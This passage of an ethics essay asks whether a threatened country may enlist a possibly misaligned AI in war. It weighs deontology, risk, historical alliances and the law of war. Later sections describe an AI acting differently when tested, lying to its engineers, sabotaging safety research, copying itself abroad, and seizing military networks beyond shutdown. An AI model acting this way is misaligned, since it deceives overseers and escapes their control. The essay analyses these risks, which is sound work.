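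Alexander's other objection is that one more endangered person can make a forbidden act permissible. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and a bomb is about to kill 999 people in an office block. The police can find it in time only by torturing the bomber's young daughter, who has done nothing wrong. They may not torture her, but if a postman then walks into the building, they may. Suppose they could also use a ladder to rescue one person from a window. That would reduce the number in danger to 999 and make torture forbidden again, so the police seem to have a reason not to rescue that person.

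Defenders can say that there is no sharp line, just as no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. That is probably true, but the police still have to decide. Allowing them to choose either way within some range does not remove the problem either, because the range has edges and one more person can move a case across one.

A better reply is that lives also count below the threshold, but the prohibition outweighs them. If it weighs as much as 1,000 lives, then with ten people in the building, torturing the girl is worse than refusing by the equivalent of 990 lives. With 999 people it is worse by one, and with 1,001 it is better by one. The postman's arrival still changes the verdict, but it hardly changes how much is at stake in getting the verdict right. The ladder is no longer a paradox either. Using it saves one life without violating the prohibition, while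 torture saves a thousand lives but violates a prohibition that weighs just as much. The police should therefore use the ladder, though this is terrible for the 999 people left inside.

Someone who thinks the prohibition collapses altogether at the threshold cannot give this reply. Alexander's description can be read that way, since he says that consequentialist principles override the others at that point. On that view, with 1,000 lives at stake, the police could torture the daughter and four hundred other children if that was what it took. A threshold that rises with each victim avoids this. At 1,000 lives per child, torturing four hundred children would require 400,000 people in danger. Walzer's "utilitarianism of extremity" sounds more like a collapse. If A's leaders understood it that way, they could ignore the strength of their neighbours' rights and simply compare the two totals.

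*How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* uses Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a constraint. Any act that goes against a constraint infringes it, and the act violates the constraint if it is also impermissible. Someone who acts against a constraint when the threshold is met infringes it without violating it, and the constraint still applies to her. That is presumably why she may do no more harm than she has to. The philosopher Saul Smilansky has argued that a deontologist who accepts thresholds is no longer a deontologist. In a thesis, Cook defends the moderate view against him, arguing that it still gives constraints the primary place.

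Perhaps some rights have no threshold. Christopher Kutz, whom Calo quotes, thinks that necessity justifies overriding some rights but that criminal law theorists have wrongly extended this to all of them. He gives the right not to be tortured as an example of one that necessity cannot override. The right of A's neighbours not to have a small risk imposed on them can't be that strong, or nobody could permissibly fly an airliner over another country.

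### When the evil is a risk

The trolley will certainly kill the workman, whereas A's AI might harm nobody. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a government can prevent the massacre of 100,000 people in two ways. One will certainly kill 8,000 people in a neutral town as a side effect. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on earth, about 8 billion people, and will otherwise harm nobody. One-millionth of 8 billion is 8,000, so both options have the same number of expected deaths.

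| View | Certain death of 8,000 | One-in-a-million chance of universal death | Treats them alike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the expected deaths of people now alive | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Use Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's 3-to-15 range, counting expected deaths | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Add up expected deaths and count future people too | Allowed | Probably forbidden | No, the gamble is worse |
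| Compare the strongest complaint that any one person has | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | No, the certain killing is worse |
| Ignore very small chances | Counts in full | Counts for nothing | No, the certain killing is worse |
| Walzer's limit against a worse disaster | Allowed only in a supreme emergency | Forbidden, if so small a chance counts | No, the gamble is worse |

If 800 billion people would otherwise be born, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing all their lives is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, far more than the 100,000 the government would save. But comparing individual complaints favours the gamble, because it raises nobody's risk of death by more than one in a million, whereas 8,000 people in the neutral town die for certain. A one-in-a-million risk is roughly that of driving a few hundred miles.

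But comparing complaints gives a strange result in another case. Suppose a pollutant gave each person on earth a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying. It would almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, and the rest would survive. Each person has the same complaint about the pollutant as about the gamble, though the gamble could leave nobody alive. Comparing complaints therefore overlooks the possibility that nobody survives, which is the worst thing about an AI that might escape everyone's control.

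Absolutists have a different difficulty, because Anscombe's ban would not cover a carefully considered gamble in which nobody aims at anyone's death. An absolutist could try to fill the gap by forbidding any act with more than, say, a one per cent chance of killing an innocent person. Two separate acts with a 0.8 per cent chance each would then be allowed, but doing both would be forbidden, because the combined chance would be almost 1.6 per cent. Countries could collectively face the same problem. If ten governments each enlisted an AI at a 0.2 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 2 per cent.

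Ignoring very small chances also causes trouble. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that it seriously damages a person's ability to decide rationally, partly because the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose A's cabinet ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and the chance of its AI seizing power is three in a million. If the engineers list ten ways the AI could do it, each with a chance of 0.3 in a million, the cabinet can ignore all ten, even though the total chance is still three in a million.

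Risk can also make it easier to justify harming people. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post, summarises a paper by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk in which three people are inside suitcases. Two are on a railway track and one is on a bridge above it, and nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop a train and save the two people on the track. Each person has a two in three chance of dying if nobody pushes it and a one in three chance if somebody does. All three therefore have a reason to want the push, although deontologists say it is wrong to push someone off a bridge to save two others. The blogger thinks deontologists have no plausible answer to this.

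They might answer that the person on the bridge has a right not to be pushed, whether or not anyone knows who she is. This answer is not very convincing if she would have voted for the push herself. So A's leaders could fairly use this argument with their own citizens, if enlisting the AI did improve everyone's chances, but not with their neutral neighbours.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

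During the Second World War, some scientists briefly thought they faced a choice of this kind. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Bethe recalled that in 1942 his colleague Edward Teller asked whether the heat of such a bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to run Los Alamos, took the question to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates this visit to July 1943 and describes him travelling from Los Alamos, but Bethe's earlier date is probably right.

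Compton's account became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an article about it in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article. Compton told Buck that it would be "[b]etter to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

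The remark about the Nazis is better attested than the figure. Nautilus reports that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Buck paraphrases Compton when she gives the figure. Later writers have also misreported it, and Horgan's article gives it as one in three million.

Bethe rejected the figure. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability, because igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he had not seen Bethe's calculations or the better ones that Emil Konopinski later made at Los Alamos. Bethe had been more guarded before a Senate committee after the war, and Time quotes him as saying that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". That may only have been a scientist's normal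 caution in front of politicians, since he said in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous answer, for example that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. The losses were still always greater than the gains. At the closest point they were about 1.6 times as great, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could have produced in a large enough volume of air. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more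 work was highly desirable.

If Compton did set the limit of three in a million that Buck describes, it matches none of the simple views. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million meant roughly 6,900 expected deaths. If the bomb was likely to save 100,000 lives, someone who counted only the living would have accepted a chance of up to about 43 in a million. An absolutist about extinction would have accepted no chance at all, which is the position that Compton's remark about Nazi rule seems to imply. Someone who counted a very large number of future people might have wanted a limit far below three in a million.

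Compton's comparison was also out of date by the time of the test in July 1945. He was weighing the danger against a Nazi victory, but Germany had surrendered in May and Japan was losing. If a chance of three in a million was the most that anyone should accept to stop Hitler, the limit should have been much lower by July. The physicists had by then calculated that there was no danger, and they were right. But calculations about nuclear weapons can be wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had assumed that one kind of lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the explosion.

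The Los Alamos physicists could exaggerate every danger and still show that the reaction would die out, but if A's engineers assumed the worst about everything they didn't understand in their AI, they would have to advise against using it. Under the trolley ratios, A could accept up to a 0.2 per cent chance of losing control, nearly 700 times Compton's limit. That 0.2 per cent limit was for a disaster only a hundred times as bad as A's defeat. If the AI could kill everyone, the permissible chance would have to be much lower.

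### Ignatieff's public tests

The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff tried to turn lesser-evil reasoning into a set of questions that a democracy could ask in public. His book *The Lesser Evil* (2004), based on lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 2003, is about terrorism. He accepts that a democracy may have to do wrong things to protect itself, and that they remain wrong even when they are necessary.

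Ignatieff first asks whether a coercive measure violates human dignity, as torture does. He then asks whether the government needs to depart from its normal legal standards, whether the departure will make citizens safer in the long run, and whether it has already tried less coercive measures. He also says that courts and legislatures must be able to examine the measure and argue against it, and that the government should respect its international obligations and the considered opinion of other nations.

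Reviewers were divided about whether these questions would restrain anyone. Ronald Steel, in the *New York Times*, called the book "an elegantly packaged manual of national self-justification". Jedediah Purdy objected in the *Michigan Law Review* that some of the tests are too vague and that Ignatieff does not explain how to weigh them against one another. Purdy's criticism is more useful. Suppose a government wants to lock up suspects without trial. It can show that this will probably prevent attacks and that ordinary policing has failed, but the courts have seen only part of the evidence and its allies object. Ignatieff's questions would reveal all of this, but he gives no rule for deciding whether a measure that passes some tests and fails others should go ahead, and a frightened government will tend to give most weight to the tests it has passed.

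Steel's complaint is less fair, because Ignatieff does set one absolute limit. He accepts indefinite detention, targeted killing and sometimes pre-emptive war, but never torture. His reason, which Calo quotes, is that a complete ban saves public servants from intolerable choices that do irremediable harm to the enemy and to themselves.

A's plan would do badly on Ignatieff's tests. Parliament and the courts would have little time to examine it, and neutral governments would certainly object if they knew about it. A's leaders could still argue that it passed the tests of effectiveness and last resort, and Ignatieff gives no rule that would stop them from treating those as decisive. His reason for banning torture would be harder for them to answer. Losing control of an AI could do irremediable harm to far more people than any torturer has, so a government that agreed with him about torture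 would have to explain why it should have more freedom with the AI.

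## What is wrong with accepting a dangerous AI's help

Ignatieff could name the act that no emergency excuses, but it is harder to say what act country A's leaders would be committing. The supreme emergency exemption concerns the deliberate killing of civilians, and A's AI would be attacking a military network. A needs an exemption only if that attack breaks some other rule, and then its lawyers have to show that the exemption covers that rule too.

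Four objections to the plan deserve an answer. A might be taking a wicked partner, using a weapon it can't control, risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, or giving away its power to govern itself. People have argued about each of these in cases that didn't involve AI.

### Whether the exemption carries over

A's lawyers argue that killing civilians on purpose is about the worst thing an army can do, so an emergency grave enough to permit it must also permit lesser wrongs, just as someone who may shoot an attacker may also knock him down.

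The argument works when the lesser act is bad in the same way as the greater one, only less so, but the rules of war guard against different things. The ambulance driver may run her red light because the time she gains is worth a small danger to other drivers. The patient's condition does not entitle her to drive without working brakes, even if the law treats bad brakes as the smaller offence, because she could then no longer tell how small the danger is.

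Writers disagree about how far the supreme emergency exemption reaches. Rawls keeps the ban on torturing prisoners, while Walzer would let a real emergency override even Norway's rights as a neutral, which have nothing to do with bombing cities. But Walzer still forbids any measure that would bring on a worse disaster. An emergency might override rules that restrain a government even after it has worked out that breaking them would do more good than harm. It can't override rules that help the government work that out, because the exemption depends on getting that calculation right.

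### A wicked ally

In 1536 Francis I, the Catholic king of France, made an alliance with Suleiman, the Muslim ruler of the Ottoman Empire, against the Catholic emperor Charles V. In 1543 the Ottoman admiral Barbarossa brought more than a hundred galleys to help the French besiege Nice, and Francis let the fleet spend the winter in Toulon. *Grotius's Doctrine of Alliances with Infidels and the Idea of Respublica Christiana* explains that Christians had called such alliances impious since the early Middle Ages. The emperor's supporters used the scandal against Francis.

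Blaise de Monluc, a French soldier who fought in these wars, defended the king in memoirs he wrote in the 1570s, partly to justify his own career. In a passage that Petris quotes in *Servez vous des corps des Turcs, et laissez les ames aux theologiens*, Monluc says that a man may make arrows out of any wood to use against his enemy. He adds that he would gladly call up all the spirits of hell, if he could, to break the head of someone who wanted to break his.

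This is a good answer to Charles V, because an attacker has no right to choose who comes to his victim's aid. B's generals could not complain about A's choice of helper either. But Monluc ignores the harm a helper may do to people other than the attacker. In June 1544 Barbarossa's men took Giglio, an island off Tuscany whose people were not attacking France. Jérôme Maurand, who travelled from Antibes to Constantinople that year, counted 632 captives and reported that the admiral had the leading townsmen beheaded in front of him.

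Cardinal Jean Du Bellay made a more careful case for the king in a speech he published in 1544, after Charles V refused him safe passage to deliver it to the German princes. He cited canon lawyers, who held that a man driven off his property by force may recover it by force, even with the help of unbelievers, if he has no other means. He also claimed that Suleiman's forces had hurt nobody but their enemy. Petris points out that Du Bellay did not mention Barbarossa's slave raids. Barbarossa had enslaved 10,000 people around Otranto in southern Italy in 1537, so the French knew that their ally took slaves.

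The cardinal's test of last resort is sound, though Francis, who also wanted Milan back, probably failed it. In 1549 Du Bellay told the emperor's ministers that a king could use the bodies of unbelievers as a court uses an executioner, and leave their souls to the Devil. He meant that the king took no share in their sins. But a court is responsible for the executions it orders. If the Turkish fleet was the king's instrument, he was responsible for any raid he could have foreseen and prevented.

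The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius dealt with the general question in *On Treaties and on Engagements Made by Delegates Exceeding their Power*, a chapter of his *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He thought treaties with non-Christians were lawful because people of every religion have natural rights. He also thought Christian rulers had a duty to unite against an impious enemy who was ravaging them, and that only unavoidable necessity or another war could excuse them.

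People in neutral countries could use this second point against A. Human beings share an interest in keeping power away from a misaligned AI, even when they are in conflict with one another, and A would be bringing one into a human conflict. The objection is strong if the AI is hostile and much weaker if it is only careless. In either case, A hardly owes solidarity to B, which is massacring A's people, and only the claims of countries outside the war should hold A back.

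The day before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, someone asked Churchill whether helping the Bolsheviks would be "bowing down in the House of Rimmon". The phrase comes from a Bible story in which an officer who has come to believe in the God of Israel asks to be forgiven for bowing in the temple of Rimmon, his king's god. Churchill saw no such conflict. According to the essay *Winston Churchill*, he answered that his only purpose was to destroy Hitler, and that he would make "at least a favourable reference to the Devil" in the House of Commons if Hitler invaded Hell.

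In his broadcast the next evening, which The Spectator's *The Big Three* quotes, he promised British aid to "any man or state who fights against Nazism". In a passage that Defense Media Network reproduces, he also said he would take back none of his words against communism, and that Russians defending their homes were fighting for free people everywhere.

This is a better defence than Monluc's, because Churchill kept his moral judgment of his ally and gave a reason that went beyond Britain's survival. He did not need the supreme emergency exemption, because Britain was helping a country to resist an invasion, and the rules of war allow that even when the country's ruler is a murderer. The period in which Walzer allows the exemption had another year to run, although Churchill wrote in the preface to *The Grand Alliance*, a volume of his war memoirs, that Britain had spent its year alone "growing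 continually in strength". Poles and Estonians, whose countries Stalin had already invaded, had good reason to fear a stronger Soviet Union, but Britain was not asking him to do them any further harm.

The joke about the Devil isn't enough to justify accepting the AI's help, because a favourable reference in the House of Commons commits a government to very little. Britain sent Stalin supplies while he commanded his own army in his own country, whereas A would be giving the AI authority inside A's own military networks.

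This is the weakest of the four complaints against A. A misaligned AI may have committed no crimes and may wish nobody ill, in which case A would not be rewarding wickedness by using it. The complaint would be serious if A knew that the AI meant to hurt people and gave it the means to do so, as France did when it fed and sheltered a fleet of slave raiders.

### A weapon whose effects nobody can limit

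Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 51(4), these include attacks with weapons that an army can't aim at a particular military target, such as the V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London in 1944 and 1945, which often missed by miles. They also include attacks that use any method or means of combat "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". An army can aim such a weapon perfectly and still break the law, because it can't control the weapon's effects.

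Disease is the obvious example of a weapon that is hard to contain. In 1942 and 1943 British scientists tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a small Scottish island. The bombs killed the sheep tethered there, and the spores stayed in the soil, so the government kept the public off the island until 1990. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so a contagious disease would be far harder to contain. Countries that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or keep such weapons, with no exception for a country that is about to be destroyed.

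The reason for banning biological weapons is a good one, even if governments gave them up because generals had little use for them. That suspicion is fair, since the same governments kept their nuclear weapons, although fallout also crosses borders, and the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. But suppose that in 1940 Britain could have either bombed German cities or released a new contagious disease in them, and that its scientists expected both to kill the same number of Germans in the first month. Someone who accepts Walzer's view of the bombing should still refuse to release the disease, because Britain could have ordered the bombing to stop but could not have recalled an epidemic that might reach Sweden, India or London.

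Lawyers could argue at length about whether Article 51(4) covers A's plan. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and it isn't clear that shutting down a computer network is violent. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law of war applies to cyber operations, generally requires injury or physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, while the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that disabling a network is enough. A's lawyers could add that every weapon sometimes fails. A missile does not become illegal because one in fifty goes astray, and an AI that usually obeys its operators may be no worse.

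The comparison with the missile is the better of these arguments, but it fails because an army knows roughly what a stray missile will do. If it fires a hundred missiles and two miss, it can expect about as much damage as two warheads cause. A could test its AI a thousand times, find that it disobeyed twice, and still have no idea how much harm disobedience would do once the system had real authority. The moral reason behind Article 51(4) applies to A's plan, whether or not the article itself legally does.

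Two recent writers on military AI disagree about how strict to be. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, says commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects within reason. If nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a particular setting, commanders may not use it there, however advanced it is, and a simpler, more predictable system may be better. The theologian Nigel Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, also worries about weapons that choose when to strike with no human able to intervene, because they lack prudence and may not recognise an enemy who is trying to surrender. But he thinks the acceptable risk rises with the threat, so some situations may be grave enough to justify even these weapons.

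Biggar is more convincing about the mistakes he has in mind. Suppose an autonomous drone might kill some soldiers who were trying to surrender, but without it a city would fall to an army that murders civilians. Filler's rule seems too strict for that case. But Biggar also requires leaders to resist wishful thinking about new technology and the habit of deferring to machines. They must consider the worst case honestly and be satisfied that it is worth risking and that they could bear it if it happened. If they could not, they should not take the risk, even if that means defeat. The just warrior then joins the pacifist in prayer and in looking for ways to resist without an army.

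In A's worst case, the AI takes over A's forces and spreads to other countries. A could not bear that outcome, and other countries would suffer too. So although Biggar starts out much more permissive than Filler, he would probably give A the same answer.

### People who never agreed to the risk

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was more powerful than the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout came down on more than sixty people living on Rongelap, an atoll about a hundred miles away, and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. One of the boat's 23 crew died that September. The US Navy evacuated the islanders two days after the test, and the following year the United States paid Japan two million dollars without admitting legal liability.

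The Americans did not intend to harm the islanders or the fishermen, but they exposed them to danger for the sake of American security, without asking them and with little or nothing in return.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a rule that explains what is wrong with A's gamble. It is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Under this rule airliners may fly over people's houses, because some of those people will themselves fly over other people's houses and nearly all of them benefit from air travel. A's neighbours would get nothing like this from the gamble, and they would hardly want a system in which every threatened country could take the same chance with everyone else's future.

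Some outsiders have a stronger complaint than others. Suppose country C borders B and expects to be its next victim. C would gain from A's victory, and its government might well agree to the plan if A asked in confidence. Country D, across an ocean, has nothing to fear from B and would gain nothing. Future generations could lose the most, and A cannot ask them.

A's best reply relies on the duty to rescue. The philosopher Victor Tadros has argued that we may sometimes make people bear a burden they would have a duty to bear anyway. If a woman in D could save a million strangers by accepting a one-in-a-million risk of death, she surely ought to accept it. A might then do her no wrong by accepting that risk on her behalf.

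This works only while the risk is small. Under the trolley ratios, A could accept up to a 0.2 per cent chance of losing control. If losing control meant that everyone died, each person on earth would face a one-in-500 chance of death, about the lifetime risk of dying on Britain's roads. We do not think anyone has a duty to give a kidney to a stranger, although the operation kills only between one donor in 3,000 and one in 10,000. Far more people are at stake in A than one kidney patient, so the duty may extend to larger risks. But A can't assure the woman in D that her risk is one in a million, or even one in 500. It would be asking her to accept a risk of unknown size for the benefit of the government imposing it.

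Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires governments to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious and irreversible harm. They are writing about peacetime regulation of AI, and they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact meaning.

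A could answer that precaution supports its plan too, since massacres are also irreversible. Precaution does support the plan for A's own citizens, who are in grave danger whatever their government does. But the woman in D is in danger only if A enlists the AI, so for her, precaution counts entirely against the plan.

The exemption might still extend to this complaint. D's rights bar A from imposing a risk on D even though A has judged the risk worthwhile, and Walzer thinks an emergency can override such constraints. But A would first have to count the possible harm to D in full, and A doesn't know how large that harm could be.

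### Handing over self-government

On 22 May 1940, as the German army raced for the Channel, the British Parliament passed an act in a single afternoon that put everyone's services and property at the government's disposal. Ministers could already detain people without trial, and now they could also tell people where to work. But the British kept the power to recover the liberty they had given up, because Parliament went on sitting and the ministers' powers would lapse unless it renewed them. In July 1942 it held a two-day debate on a motion of no confidence in Churchill's direction of the war.

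On 10 July 1940, after France's defeat, its National Assembly voted by 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain's government full powers to write a new constitution. The next day Pétain made himself head of state and adjourned parliament until he chose to recall it, so its members could no longer meet to take back the powers they had given him.

Grotius drew a similar distinction between treaties. Some put heavy burdens on the weaker side, such as paying money, pulling down forts or handing over ships, but leave it sovereign. Others reduce its sovereignty. Carthage's second treaty with Rome, for example, barred it from going to war without the Roman people's consent. A conditional surrender transfers sovereignty completely. Grotius also repeated Demosthenes' warning against leagues that come too close to servitude. The English philosopher John Locke went further in his *Second Treatise of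 Government*, arguing that legislators can't give their power to anyone else because the people have only lent it to them. On that view, the French deputies gave away power that belonged to the people.

Locke's rule is hard to accept without exceptions. A people may surrender to escape a massacre, and few of us would blame its leaders. If A had to choose between extermination by B and rule by an AI that kept A's people alive, rule by the AI might well be the lesser evil for A.

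Surrender to a human conqueror usually leaves some hope, though. Conquerors run out of money, lose other wars and die. They also need the people they rule to grow food and run the trains, so those people can strike, hide or revolt. An AI that controlled an army and did not depend on anyone's labour might never have to give anything back. This is speculation, but A's government would be betting its descendants' freedom that the speculation is wrong. Walzer's defence of the exemption would not help, because a government can't permanently end its community's self-government in order to preserve that community's common life.

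Under A's plan, the AI would not make laws, ministers would keep their offices, and the country could still hold elections after the war. But whoever controls an army's communications is well placed to control the government, which is why people planning a coup often start with the radio station and the telephone exchange. The cabinet would also direct the war partly on reports from a system its engineers had caught lying, so some of the cabinet's decisions might really be the AI's.

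A useful question is whether A's ministers could end the arrangement at any time without the AI's cooperation. If they had a separate, tested means of cutting the system off, they would be in much the same position as the British Parliament in 1940. Without one, they would be relying on the AI to hand back its authority, as the French deputies relied on Pétain.

### Who answers for what the AI does

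Suleiman and Stalin were untrustworthy, but they had reasons to keep their word. As Grotius points out, when one side breaks a treaty, the other is released from it. That threat works when the side tempted to cheat still needs something from the other. Francis could close Toulon to Barbarossa's ships, and Britain could stop sending convoys to Russia. If A's AI broke an agreement after A had given it authority over the networks, A would be released from its own promises but would not automatically get that authority back. A could try to hold back part of what it promised until the end of the war, but its engineers don't know what the AI wants, or whether it wants anything that A could withhold.

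It may also be unclear who made the promise. Grotius says that a small part of a people can't bind the rest, and that a delegate's promise needs the sovereign's approval. If A ran hundreds of copies of the system, a promise from one of them might not bind the others.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon really makes its own choices, it is unfair to blame its programmers or commander for them. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can punish it. He thought an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the people it kills, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

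Filler gives the strongest reply, which is that intention has always belonged to the people who use a weapon, and that a commander who delegates a task stays responsible for it. The navy removes a captain whose officers cause a collision while she is asleep in her cabin, because it was her job to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler says that a gap in accountability arises only when institutions choose to leave one. He worries about leaders who treat a computer's recommendation as a "moral car wash" and feel that the decision was never really theirs. Detailed records of what a system considered may even make it easier to tell which human is to blame.

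Filler is right about blame, and this makes things worse for A's leaders because they have read the test reports. They could not claim that the AI surprised them, and they would have to answer for whatever it did. Filler's rule against systems that nobody reliably understands would also condemn the decision to use it. He does say that refusing a rigorously constrained AI can be wrong too, because a commander who rejects a more precise system in favor of a familiar but clumsier method is accepting civilian deaths that she could have avoided. But A's AI is not rigorously constrained.

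Even so, blaming the right person achieves only part of what punishment normally achieves. Captains take care partly because they don't want to lose their ships, and a captain's officers take care partly because they fear her. Punishing A's ministers might frighten the next cabinet, but it wouldn't restrain the AI, and no minister could repair the damage if it got loose. Filler says little about this because he thinks talk of runaway machines distracts from the nearer danger that commanders will stop using their own judgment.

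### The weightiest complaint on each view

None of the main moral views would treat the ally's wickedness as the main complaint in A's case. They disagree about the other complaints. Pope Leo's demand for a chain of responsibility suggests the complaint that no one can answer for the AI.

| View | Weightiest complaint against A | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walzer's exemption | Handing over self-government | The exemption protects a community's common life, and A might end that life itself |
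| Rawls's exemption | The risk to other peoples | Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere, and A's remedy might do so too |
| Anscombe's absolute ban | Effects that nobody can limit | Ignoring what the AI might do would show the lack of scruple that can make unintended killing murder |
| Threshold deontology | The risk to people who never agreed | They have done nothing to lose their rights, so A must be preventing a much greater harm |
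| Adding up consequences | Effects that nobody can limit | A small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a likely defeat |
| Pope Leo's conditions | The lack of anyone to answer for the AI | Others must be able to identify and verify the chain of responsibility |

The differences would matter if A could remove one objection but not the others. If the governments of C and D both agreed to the plan after seeing the test records, that would largely satisfy a threshold deontologist, at least about people now alive, but it would not address Walzer's worry that A might lose its self-government. If instead A could reliably shut the AI out of A's networks but could not stop it copying itself to computers abroad, Walzer's worry about A's common life would mostly disappear, but D's people would be in as much danger as before.

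Limiting what the AI could do would help with all of these problems, because the danger to D and the danger to A's self-government both come from effects that A can't control. This lack of control is also the complaint that an emergency does least to answer. If B's army is closer, A has a stronger reason to override its neighbours' rights, but A knows no more about what the AI might do.

A could limit the AI's role by keeping it on isolated machines, having it design the attack on B's network, and letting A's own engineers check the plan and carry it out. The engineers might miss something the AI had hidden in the code, and the attack would certainly be slower. But the AI would have no authority over A's forces and no direct route to anyone else's computers. A would then be using the AI much more like a tool than an ally, and might not need an exemption at all.

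## The argument for enlisting the AI, premise by premise

Suppose A's engineers work out how long the cautious version would take, with the AI on isolated machines and people checking and launching its attack. The answer is two months, and B's army will reach A's capital in three weeks. A's leaders are then back with the original plan, which gives the AI wide authority over the military networks and freedom to act beyond them. Their case for it would have to go roughly like this:

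1. A supreme emergency can permit a measure that the rules of war otherwise forbid.
2. B's threat to A is a supreme emergency.
3. The AI's help is necessary to stop B and likely to work.
4. Accepting the help does not endanger the very good that A is trying to save.
5. A's leaders may impose the risk on the people who would bear it.
6. So A may enlist the AI.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Walzer's doctrine supplies the first three premises, and his warning about a worse disaster suggests the fourth, but he was not writing about a helper with aims of its own. Absolutists reject premise 1. A's war satisfies premise 2 about as well as any war could, and premise 5 depends largely on who has the right to decide for the people at risk. An AI helper makes the most difference to premises 3 and 4.

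### What "likely to work" means

A missile that hits its target in 95 trials out of 100 will probably hit about as often in war. Trials are a less reliable guide to A's AI because, unlike a missile, it might behave better when its makers are watching. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result. They also point out that trainers reward a system for what it does and mostly can't see why it does it, so systems with very different goals can behave alike until they are put to use.

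Suppose the AI disables a replica of B's network in 95 trials out of 100. A now knows that the AI can do the job. But an AI that wanted access to A's networks for its own purposes would try just as hard to pass, so the engineers learn almost nothing about its loyalty from the result. If they thought before the trials that there was a 50% chance it was loyal, they should still think the chance is about 50% afterwards.

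On the earlier figures, A has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without the AI and a 70 per cent chance with its honest help. Suppose defeat is certain if the AI cheats, by passing A's plans to B or shutting down A's communications. Then enlisting the AI improves A's chances if the probability of honest help is more than one in seven. For A to be more likely than not to survive, that probability has to be above 71 per cent.

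A's lawyers would prefer the lower figure. A country that is nearly beaten has little left to lose from betrayal, so almost any offer of help looks likely to do some good. That standard is reasonable for someone risking her own life, but too weak for a government that is also risking other people's, because the standard would allow wilder schemes the closer A came to defeat. Primoratz, who wants very strong reasons to believe that a forbidden measure will work, would presumably want a figure well above 71 per cent.

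Even an AI that wanted to keep its new authority would have a good reason to beat B, whose troops might otherwise capture or destroy the computers it runs on. A's leaders might think it very likely to help against B while trusting it with nothing else, as princes have done with ambitious mercenaries. But its good conduct during the war would then be no evidence about its conduct afterwards. The more A relies on the AI's desire for power to support premise 3, the harder premise 4 is to defend.

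This reasoning also assumes that the AI needs A. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Lukas Gloor that an escaped superintelligence could send copies of its code to foreign governments, ideally ones "who have little to lose and a lot to gain". A government three weeks from destruction fits that description. If an AI from outside offered to help A, A would have to ask whether B had received the same offer, since an AI with copies on both sides wouldn't need a particular side to win.

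### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that a small group of researchers published in April 2025, imagines a committee that has to judge necessity when a suspect AI is already at work. OpenBrain, an American company, relies on a system called Agent-4 for most of its research and for its cybersecurity. An older AI that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind.

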